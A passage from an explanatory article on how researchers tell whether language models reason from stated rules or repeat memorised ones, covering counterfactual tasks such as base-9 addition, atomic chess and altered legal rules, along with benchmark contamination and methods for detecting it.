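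Finally, one can't tell how bad a model's score is without a human comparison group. Malek and colleagues meant their altered puzzles to be obvious but didn't report testing them on people. In the riddle study, people got 80.5% of the altered riddles right, so the models' 50.7% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had evidently memorised many of the riddles. People who already knew the riddles would be a closer match. Someone who has known the cowboy riddle since childhood, for example, might also answer that Friday is the horse.

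## Changing the rules the model must reason from

Researchers take a task that models do well, replace a familiar rule with a rare or invented one, and state the new rule in full. They then check whether accuracy holds, as it should if the model works from the stated rule. The lease that requires two months' notice instead of the usual one month is a small example of this method.

### Counterfactual tasks

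In *Reasoning or Reciting*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks with altered rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under conditions w. The default conditions are those most text assumes, such as base 10 in arithmetic. The experimenter changes w but keeps the general procedure the same. If the task is equally hard under both sets of conditions, a drop in accuracy under the changed conditions means that the model's method depends on the default.

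Addition in base 9 is an example. The digits run from 0 to 8, and you carry at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 62, the right-hand digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which gives 0 and a carried 1. The left-hand digits and the carried 1 also add up to nine, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, this is 25 + 56 = 81, or 9².) Adding as in base 10 gives 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9.

Wu and colleagues gave models 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. Outside base 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so every one was a divergent question. They also checked whether the model understood the base by asking which number comes after a given one, such as 18, which is followed by 20 in base 9. These are the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which they told to think step by step.

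| Base | Next number | Sums | Sums, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misunderstanding the base explains only part of the drop. Half of the next-number questions required a carry. Even if GPT-4 made all its base-9 mistakes on that half, it carried correctly 80% of the time, and at that rate it would get 64% of sums with two carries right. The base-9 sums were also slightly harder, because the selection removed all sums without a carry, which make up about a quarter of random sums in base 10. But this can't account for much of the drop, because GPT-4 got nearly every sum right in base 10.

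Bases 8 and 9 are about equally hard to work in by hand, and the habit of using base 10 interferes with both. Yet GPT-4 scored 22 points higher in base 8 than in base 9, and base 8 appears more often in text because programmers use it. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 likewise did best at chords in drop D, which guitarists use often. GPT-4 therefore seems to do better with more common rules, even when none of them is the default.

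The last column of the table shows that the base-9 score more than doubled when GPT-4 was given sixteen worked examples. The model could therefore do much better than it did with only a description of the base. It failed at first at least partly because it didn't use the right method without examples.

Some rule changes are weak tests because a simple substitution turns the new problem back into the old one. When Wu and colleagues rewrote sensible premises as false ones in the logic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 82.7%. They suspect that a model could change a replacement word such as "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the original problem. Swapping the knights and bishops in chess lowered accuracy more. GPT-4 could identify where the pieces now stood, but its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

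### Majority, minority and invented rules of law

American law naturally has the kind of variation that Wu and colleagues had to construct. States often answer the same legal question differently, so a rule may hold in most states or only a few. Doyle and Tucker (2026) used this variation in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* and added hypothetical rules that no state has adopted. They treated how common a rule is among the states as a proxy for how well the training text covers it.

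The study covers damages (the money a court awards for a loss), hearsay, and noncompete agreements (employees' promises not to work for a competitor after they leave). Each query began with the same instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question. It then gave a majority, minority or hypothetical rule and one of the 8 to 12 fact patterns for the relevant area of law. Doyle and Tucker kept the facts straightforward and built each pattern so that the choice of rule changed the outcome.

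Changing the definition of hearsay can test whether a model reasons from the rule it is given. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that under the federal rule, hearsay is a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A witness's testimony that Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that Tom was in town. Arthur's remark to Bill, in English, that Mary robbed the bank is not hearsay if the lawyer offers it to prove that Arthur knew English, because it shows this whether or not Mary robbed the bank. If an invented rule instead counts every out-of-court statement as hearsay, whatever its purpose, Arthur's remark becomes hearsay. A model that still says it isn't, because it is offered only to show that he knew English, has applied the usual rule instead of the stated one.

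Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worse on hypothetical ones and worst on minority rules.

| Explanation | Accuracy it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from the stated rule | About equal on all three |
| Familiarity alone | Majority, then minority, then hypothetical |
| Interference from the majority rule | Majority first, the other two lower |
| *Observed* | *Majority, then hypothetical, then minority* |

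Models did not do worst on the rules that exist nowhere, as they should have if accuracy depended only on how often they had seen a rule. Doyle and Tucker therefore suggest that errors also come from interference, in which a common rule disrupts the use of an uncommon one that it contradicts.

Interference alone does not explain the whole order, because hypothetical rules can contradict the majority rule as much as minority rules do. Perhaps law books usually discuss a minority rule next to the majority rule, so that stating the minority rule also brings up the majority rule, while an invented rule has no such association. Or perhaps an invented rule resembles an exam hypothetical, which students have to take as given. A researcher could compare these explanations by changing the labels, for example by presenting a real minority rule as the law of a fictional country. If accuracy rises, the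 rule's presentation matters as well as its content.

### Other explanations of the order

The observed order could also arise because some rules are harder to apply than others. Most states may have adopted the majority rules partly because they are easy to apply, and the researchers presumably wrote the hypothetical rules for the test and made them clear. Minority rules had neither advantage, and some may carry odd exceptions from old cases. A model that reasoned from every rule it was given, but sometimes made mistakes on complicated ones, would then produce the same order.

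One way to check whether minority rules are simply harder is to restate each rule about invented institutions, so that no familiar rule competes with it. If models still do worst on the minority rules, those rules are harder. Petty et al. (2026) use invented rules outside law. Their program generates random grammars with up to 500 rules, and models have to decide whether a given string obeys them. For example, a small grammar might allow "bap dut" and let "bap" be added before any allowed string if "dut" is added after it. This permits "bap bap dut dut" but not "bap dut dut". Nobody has written about these grammars before, so no familiar rule competes with them, and falling accuracy on larger grammars measures difficulty.

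The number of fact patterns also limits how precisely scores can be compared. With at most 12 in each of three areas, each kind of rule has at most 36. If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 36), or about 6.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, if they are independent, is about 9.4 points, so a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. Using the same fact patterns under every rule makes the comparison more precise. Testing more models on the same fact patterns helps much less, since a badly written one can cause errors in all of them.

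Unclear wording is easier to deal with, because the researcher can state each rule in several ways and check whether the model's scores on the rules stay in the same order. Testing people on the same rules would help with all of these problems. Doyle and Tucker point out that asking a model to apply hypothetical rules resembles the way law schools test students, so suitable participants would not be hard to find. If law students also did worst on the minority rules, the rules themselves would probably be the cause, though students might suffer from the same interference.

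Changing the names in a legal text but not its rule tests whether a model relies on recognising the case. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, replaced the case names and citations in passages from court opinions with fictitious ones and asked GPT-4o to pick the holding, the legal point that a cited case decided. Its score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. So the model wasn't relying heavily on recognising the cases by name. But a model that always applied the majority rule would also pass this test, because the rule is the same in both versions.

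### Results on newer models

The strongest recent evidence of interference comes from *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a chess variant in which every capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece and the neighbouring pieces. Taking an undefended knight with the queen is usually excellent in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess it loses the queen.

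Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They had each model play the same positions under both sets of rules and measured how much its moves reduced its estimated chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When they removed the statement of the atomic rules, the models played far worse, so the models had been using the rules to some extent.

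These ratios could partly reflect the fact that atomic chess is more dangerous, since a single explosion can end the game. A program that picks legal moves at random would show how much of the difference comes from that danger, because it has no habits to overcome. But Co and Konuganti also compared the two games on positions they had not selected for conflict, and there the gap was no longer visible. If atomic chess were just harder for the models, the gap should appear in those positions too. Interference explains why it appears mainly where the ordinary best move is wrong.

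Tax law allows a more controlled change of rule, because a researcher can alter the numbers in a statute without changing its structure. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators*, did this with SARA, a set of tax cases whose statutes and facts also exist as a computer program. They changed amounts in both the text and the program, gave the models the new text, and ran the program to get the new correct answers. A different threshold can change which provisions apply, but it shouldn't make the statute harder to read.

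Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that the models' performance was unstable when rules and cases changed. Hybrid systems, in which a language model only translates the facts into code and a logic program applies the statute, held up better. This would be expected if familiarity with the original statute interferes with a model's reasoning, since the logic program uses only the rules it is given. But the logic program also avoids the arithmetic mistakes that language models often make. In earlier work the paper cites, GPT-5 calculated the exact tax in only 76% of cases under the original statute. Part of the hybrids' advantage therefore comes from correct arithmetic, and only the part that grows when the statute changes can come from interference.

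Famous but counterintuitive research findings also help separate the effect of rarity from interference by popular intuition. In one well-known experiment, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the effects of policies like this one, and they got the daycare case right only 39% of the time. Across cases, the number of citations a finding had received did not detectably predict accuracy. Citations only roughly measure how often ordinary text describes a finding, so the study could have missed a weak effect of familiarity. Still, models can evidently get a well-documented finding wrong when it contradicts a popular intuition. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 in counterintuitive cases. Starting from even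 odds, those increases would bring accuracy to 95% and 83% respectively.

### Do people also do worse?

Most people would be slow and error-prone in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason. Wu and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that people may do worse when time is short, but expect them to manage given time to think and revise. They had no human participants, but they point out that worked examples give a model something like extra time. Even after 16 examples, a gap remained between base 10 and most other bases. A gap also remained on the atomic chess positions after extra reasoning.

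A drop in performance after a rule change proves little by itself, because models can also do badly on unfamiliar material when the usual rules still apply. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting made illegal moves in a third of all positions, and in at least 70% of those least like its training data. The test used the ordinary rules of chess, so the model had no conflicting set of rules to fall back on. It seems to have lost track of what the pieces could do.

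Longer problems are another place where difficulty can look like echoing. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit ones in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the gentler fall in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But small errors compound. If GPT-4 got each column of a base-9 sum right 62% of the time, it would get two columns right 38% of the time and four columns 15% of the time, very close to its actual scores of 38.6% and 14.6%. (In bases 11 and 16 the scores fell faster than this.)

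Including questions that have the same answer under the old and new rules helps show why a model does worse under the new one. Accuracy should fall on these questions too if the new rule is hard to apply, but stay high if the problem is interference from the old rule. Arithmetic is poorly suited to this test, because the base-9 sums with the same answer in base 10 are exactly the ones without a carry, which are easier in any base. In law, a researcher can write cases where the two rules agree and cases where they differ, with equally complicated facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) has a similar baseline for yes-or-no questions about causes, on which GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% when the stated facts agreed with what they had learned.

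### What the wrong answers reveal

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail for different reasons. Suppose each gets 40 of 100 base-9 sums right. If 50 of the first model's 60 wrong answers are the base-10 answers, such as 89 for 27 + 62 (which is 100 in base 9), it is mostly adding in base 10. If only 3 of the second model's wrong answers are base-10 answers, and the rest show no pattern, it is probably trying to add in base 9 and making mistakes.

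| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Carries at nine both times (correct) |
| 89 | Adds in base 10 |
| 90 | Carries at nine once, then writes 2 + 6 + 1 as 9 |
| 108 | Adds in base 10, then converts 89 to base 9 |
| 97, 112 and so on | No obvious rule |

The answers 90 and 108 mix the two rules. Even 89 takes some reasoning, since it depends on the numbers in the question. A solver that answers 89 ignores the premise about the base but takes correct steps from a rule it is repeating.

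Some errors will match the familiar rule by accident. One can estimate how many from the rate at which errors match another rule that nobody mentioned, such as base 8, in which 27 + 62 is 111. If 50 wrong answers match base 10 and one matches base 8, accident is not a plausible explanation. A match shows that habit determined the answer, but not that the model is more prone to habit than a person, because people would also sometimes write 89, the base-10 answer, especially when tired or hurried.

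Checking whether a model's wrong answers match the familiar rule doesn't work when there are only two possible answers. If the question is whether evidence is hearsay, and the familiar and altered rules disagree on the facts, every wrong answer matches the familiar rule. A model that guessed at random would seem to be repeating that rule whenever it was wrong. Questions about the amount of damages work better, because a wrong amount may or may not match the one the majority rule gives. The altered tax cases of Kordjamshidi and colleagues also work better, because applying the original statute to the same facts gives the exact sum a model would report if it used the law it remembered. In the altered muddy children puzzles of Gabay and colleagues, the standard formula can likewise give a specific wrong round.

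Reading the model's written reasoning can show where it went wrong. Co and Konuganti found a recurring error in which the model correctly works out that a move is bad under the rules of atomic chess, then plays it anyway. Counting only final moves would classify this error as the old habit, while testing only whether the model understands the rules would classify it as a success.

The original lease question, whether five weeks' notice was enough, can only be answered "yes" or "no", so it is better to ask for the last day to give notice. If the lease ends on 31 December and requires two months' notice, that day is 31 October. A model that answers 30 November has used the usual one-month rule, while one that answers 2 November has probably miscounted.

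## Ruling out that the answer was in the training data

A model that answers 31 October to the lease question may have applied the two-month rule, or it may have seen the same question and its answer during training. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination is a particular problem for divergent questions, which work only because a model that repeats its training text should get them wrong. If that text includes the answers, the model can give the valid answer by repeating it.

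### Copies, rewordings and practice

The simplest kind of contamination is an exact copy of the answer in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a sceptical essay about AI. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking anything up, and many of the tasks OpenAI audited had faulty tests or descriptions.

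A training text can also reveal the answer to a test question without sharing a sentence with it. Soft contamination is the presence of reworded or equivalent versions of test questions in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. An exercise about a gym membership that ends on 31 December and requires two months' notice is therefore a duplicate of the lease question.

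Practice at one type of task can raise a model's score even if the training data contains none of the test questions. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) imagine a mathematician who prepares for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving every past problem. Besides mathematics, she learns that every assumption in a problem is necessary and that the statement to prove is always true, which helps at the Olympiad but hardly anywhere else. The training data may also contain facts the model was supposed to work out. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test of matching dates to days of the week. None of the test's records appeared in the training tables, but 844 unrelated records paired dates with weekdays, so a model could recall a weekday instead of calculating it.

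If the training data contains an exact copy of a test question, a model can answer it while ignoring the premises. A model that has only practiced on similar questions still has to apply what it learned to the details of the new one, so a score raised by practice may reflect real but narrow reasoning.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Most companies keep their models' training text secret, but Olmo 3's is public. Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks (published sets of test questions). MuSR contains reasoning problems in the form of stories, ZebraLogic logic-grid puzzles, MBPP short programming exercises, and CodeForces contest programming problems.

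The researchers searched for duplicates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% random sample of its pre-training text, about 260 gigabytes in all. For each programming problem, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages, up to 100 from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those that Flash had marked as duplicates.

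The researchers found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the CodeForces problems. The data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, which the Olmo team has since removed, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The duplicate counts depend heavily on the second check, in which Gemini 3 Flash judged whether candidates were duplicates. On hand-labelled pairs, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, and at that rate it would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates more than 99% of the time. The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces one because about 40% of the closest matches to MBPP problems were marked as duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

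To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned (further trained) Olmo 3 on copies or equivalent versions of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field.

| Benchmark and training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
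|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before | 66.0% (whole set) | | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, equivalent versions | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, before | 36.9% (whole set) | | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, before | 46.4% (whole set) | | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
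| MBPP, equivalent versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Fine-tuning on duplicates of some MuSR questions raised accuracy by up to 22 points, and by the same amount on questions whose duplicates the model had never seen. Remembered answers can't explain that, so the model must have learned how to handle this kind of problem, perhaps partly by imitating Claude's solutions. Fine-tuning on exact copies of some MBPP problems raised accuracy by 17 points on those problems but by only 2 on the rest, as one would expect if the model mostly remembered solutions. Training on passages that resembled MuSR questions but didn't duplicate them changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

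Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it reaches the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. The MuSR result fits that description, since accuracy stayed flat on its control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. After training on equivalents of MBPP's programming problems, accuracy rose by 12 points on the remaining control, HumanEval, which also consists of programming problems. The experiment shows clearly that training on duplicates can raise scores on questions they don't duplicate, but not how far the improvement extends.

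The researchers also tried a more realistic rate of duplication. If 40% of the 0.1% of training passages closest to a given problem duplicate it, then duplicates make up 0.4 × 0.001 of the training data, or 4 examples in 10,000. They took 10,000 training examples, replaced 500 of them with four equivalent versions each of 125 MuSR questions, and trained three models on this set. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on the clean set. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap opened because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate is realistic for simple programming exercises, which the estimate is based on. Olmo 3's own training data had no MuSR duplicates, so duplicates presumably didn't affect its real MuSR score.

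Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the model improves on the target benchmark but not on the control, that suggests shallow generalisation. They also recommend refreshing benchmarks continuously or drawing questions from a growing pool. Finally, they propose building an open model that recognises duplicates, so that developers can filter them out and report how many they found.

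### Looking for traces of the test

Four common methods of detecting contamination need different kinds of access to the model.

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches the training text for runs of words from the test | Training text |
| Masked option | Hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to restore it | Outputs only |
| CoDeC | Checks whether extra examples lower the model's confidence | Token probabilities |
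| Zero-CoT Probe | Forces an answer without reasoning, on original and altered questions | Outputs only |

A typical overlap search takes every run of 13 consecutive words in each question and looks for it in the training data. This works for exact copies but misses nearly all soft contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied this filter to the duplicates they had confirmed, it caught 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters they tried, combined, caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

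Someone without access to the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, 67%, but the sample included only nine philosophy questions. A match shows only that a developer could have collected the question for training.

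The masked-option method, which Deng and colleagues introduced, hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. The wording of a wrong option is usually hard to guess, so a model that restores it exactly has probably seen the question before. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that commercial models could often restore the option exactly. But some options can be guessed because they follow a pattern, as when 40 is missing after 10, 20 and 30. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that models sometimes guessed the hidden option even in new questions. The right baseline is therefore the model's success rate on new questions of the same style.

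Without that baseline, the results are easy to misread. Reddy M and Karmakar concluded that six models had memorised 72.5% of the MMLU questions. They counted a question as memorised if the model restored at least half of a hidden option's words or filled in one word missing from the question. They compared performance on the missing-word task with picking a word at random, though a fluent reader can often fill such a gap. The models restored only 14% of the hidden options exactly. DeepSeek-R1 restored none exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches and scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions. That looks more like a fault in how the researchers' program read its output than a special kind of memory.

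Two variants do not involve guessing at wording. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes one that compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. Since the order usually has no bearing on the answers, a higher probability for the published order suggests that the model has seen the benchmark before. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes the other, which replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, because the new options are often plainly irrelevant. A model that has memorised the benchmark may recognise all the options as correct answers and have trouble choosing between them.

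CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, is the method of Zawalski and colleagues. It starts from the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a question x. The tester then places another question from the same dataset in front of x, measures again, and takes the difference:

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra question − log-probability without it

The extra question usually raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar material because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the material, it has little left to learn, and the extra text can disrupt the memorised sequence of words, so confidence falls. The CoDeC score is the share of questions for which confidence falls (Δ is negative).

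On models with published training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, and Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. But unseen datasets with very varied contents can reach 60%, because a random extra example is only a distraction. It therefore helps to compare several models on the same dataset. A high score also doesn't show that a model saw any particular question. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the questions they left out scored high too.

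In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored 1.3%, while Qwen3-4B scored 28% and Falcon3-3B scored 78%. Qwen3-4B scored 46% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the researchers infer that a model could solve much of that test by recall. This inference goes too far, because the score counts drops in confidence, not answers the model could recall.

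Commercial models rarely reveal token probabilities, so *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of CoDeC that uses only outputs. It asks for the next token at up to 16 places in a text, with and without extra examples, and counts how often the examples turn a right prediction into a wrong one or the reverse. This version worked about as well as the original on open models but not on commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always replied conversationally instead of continuing the text, and the scores of Kimi and DeepSeek models on older datasets were close to their scores on material from 2026. The method also loses sensitivity as models improve, because extra examples rarely change predictions that are already right.

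### Taking the reasoning away

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorised answers with the Zero-CoT Probe, which removes the chain of thought. A model that writes out its reasoning may solve seen and unseen problems equally well, which hides any memorised answers. If it has to answer immediately, it should do better on the problems whose answers it remembers.

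In one example, the model has to work out how many pages each of 6 books has if the stack is 12 inches thick and 80 pages make an inch. The answer is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. The altered version has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. For open models, the tester starts the reply with "The final answer is", so the model only has to fill in the number. For closed models, the tester has to ask for the answer alone. A model that can do such sums without writing out the steps should get both versions right about equally often, while a model that has memorized the original answer should do better on the original.

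Qwen2.5-Math had trained on the MATH problems that the researchers used. When forced to answer immediately, it got 49% of the originals right and 31% of the altered versions. Rewording the originals without changing the numbers only reduced its accuracy to 43%, so this test can also detect reworded copies of training problems. On GSM1K, a set of problems published after the model's training, it got 23% of the originals right and 22% of the altered versions. These similar scores suggest that the model didn't do worse on the altered MATH problems because they were harder to answer immediately.

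Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the difference into a "Contamination Confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For p below about 0.37, they calculate

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), and then C = B / (B + 1)

B is the largest likelihood ratio in favour of contamination that the p-value could support, so C is the highest probability of contamination it could support, assuming even prior odds. With p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and C is about 0.71. The paper intends C to measure severity, but C doesn't do that well either, because with enough questions even a small difference brings it close to 1.

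The probe can fail on closed models that reason before replying regardless of the prompt. It also shows only that the model had a remembered answer available. The same model may still work out the answer when it is free to write out its reasoning. Whether the written steps produced the answer is a separate question about their faithfulness.

### How later training hides contamination

Contamination is much harder to detect after the training that makes models good at long reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tried ten detection methods on them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than a model trained only on clean data.

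At first, several methods could detect which questions the model had seen. One, which measures the probability the model assigns to the text, ranked a seen question above an unseen one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, using only clean questions. The figure fell to 61%, and after 156 training steps the method was close to guessing. The model still benefited from having seen the questions, scoring 5 points more than a clean model after the same reinforcement learning.

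The researchers trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that ignores updates that would move a token's probability too far in one step. Their analysis suggests that clipping narrows the gap between the probabilities of correct answers to seen and unseen questions, and most detectors depend on that gap. When they removed clipping, the 75% figure fell by only 2 points.

In a second experiment, they trained finished reasoning models on benchmark questions and worked solutions as the last step. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly every detector performed close to chance. The training had also made the models more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark. The MuSR results suggest that training on half of a benchmark can improve a model on all of it, so a method that compares the two halves finds no difference.

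The ten methods did not include CoDeC or the Zero-CoT Probe, but Lan and colleagues tested their probe on models that had trained on paraphrased questions and then gone through GRPO, and it still detected the contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* describes another method, which prompts a model for a second, different solution and treats similar patterns of uncertainty in the two as a sign of memorisation. For now, a clean result on any of these tests is weak evidence that a model never saw the questions. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

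### Changing the question slightly

A researcher who can't find out whether a model saw a question can alter the question so that a remembered answer is wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ann must be the knight and Ben the knave, because if Ann were a knave, Ben would be a knight and his claim would be false. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," Ann is the knave and Ben the knight, so a model that repeats the first solution gets both people wrong.

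Xie and colleagues combine accuracy on the original puzzles with consistency, the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

A model with 90% accuracy and 70% consistency scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.27. Out of 100 puzzles, it solves 90 in their original form and 63 of those after the change, which leaves 27 that it solves only in the original form. The score has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

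Some of the 0.27 may come from random mistakes rather than memory. A model that reasons about every puzzle but makes a random mistake on one in ten would have 90% accuracy and 90% consistency, for a score of 0.09. The model's score on puzzles it can't have seen is a baseline for such mistakes. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on some puzzles and held out others. Memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, and reached about 0.5 on the hardest of these, which had eight people.

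Rewording a puzzle hurt performance less than changing its logic. When the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's score rose to about 0.8. The cause is probably interference from the usual meaning of "knight", as with the rules of atomic chess, more than memory of particular puzzles. Senatorov and colleagues similarly redefined each arithmetic sign in GSM8K, so that any memorised answer would be wrong. A model can fail such problems because the rule is unfamiliar as well as because it has memorised answers.

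The models memorised puzzles but also learned to reason about them. Even when Xie and colleagues trained them only on answers, the models generally improved on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than those in training. As training went on, they also became more consistent on the training puzzles they had solved. A model with a high memorisation score may therefore still do well on new questions of the same kind.

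### Questions newer than the model

Researchers can also rule out exact copies by testing a model on problems from contests held after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. They can compare the model's accuracy on contests before and after the cutoff, and use human contestants' scores to check whether the later problems were harder.

Testing a model on material published after its training cutoff is an imperfect check, because companies don't always publish the cutoff and later post-training can add newer material. Lau and colleagues used the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, as their example of unseen text but couldn't rule out that two of the models had seen some of it. Contest writers also reuse ideas, so a new problem may closely resemble one published years ago, and a model may already know the method even if the problem is too new for it to have copied the solution.

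Forecasts are a stronger test because the event hasn't happened when the model answers, so the outcome can't be in its training data. But a forecast can still echo popular opinion. If most commentators expect a central bank to cut interest rates, a model can predict the cut by repeating them and will often be right. To show that it reasons, the model needs to do better than the consensus at the time over many questions, especially those where the evidence in the prompt points away from that consensus.

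Forecasts take time to resolve, so researchers may use a backtest instead. They give a model only documents from before a chosen date and check its predictions against what happened next. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, and instructing it to ignore the outcome doesn't remove it from the weights. Models trained only on text from before the chosen date avoid this problem if no later text has slipped into their training data.

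*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) studied this leak. Language models and other programs proposed research questions in astronomy as of four dates between 2010 and 2024, and a judge model checked what later papers had done with them. The latest test period came after the language model's training, so the model could not have known the outcomes for that period. If leaked knowledge had helped it choose questions that science would soon answer, that advantage should have disappeared in the last period. Instead, later papers answered about the same share of its questions in every period, and that share was no higher than for questions from random templates.

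The model's questions also resembled the wording of later papers more closely than the other programs' questions did. This was true in the last period too, so at least part of the resemblance must come from the model having learned what astronomers like to write about, rather than from a leak. The measurements are rough, since two people who labelled the outcomes independently reached an agreement score of only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In August 2026 Mao published 200 more questions to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030.

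### Proofs that nobody had written

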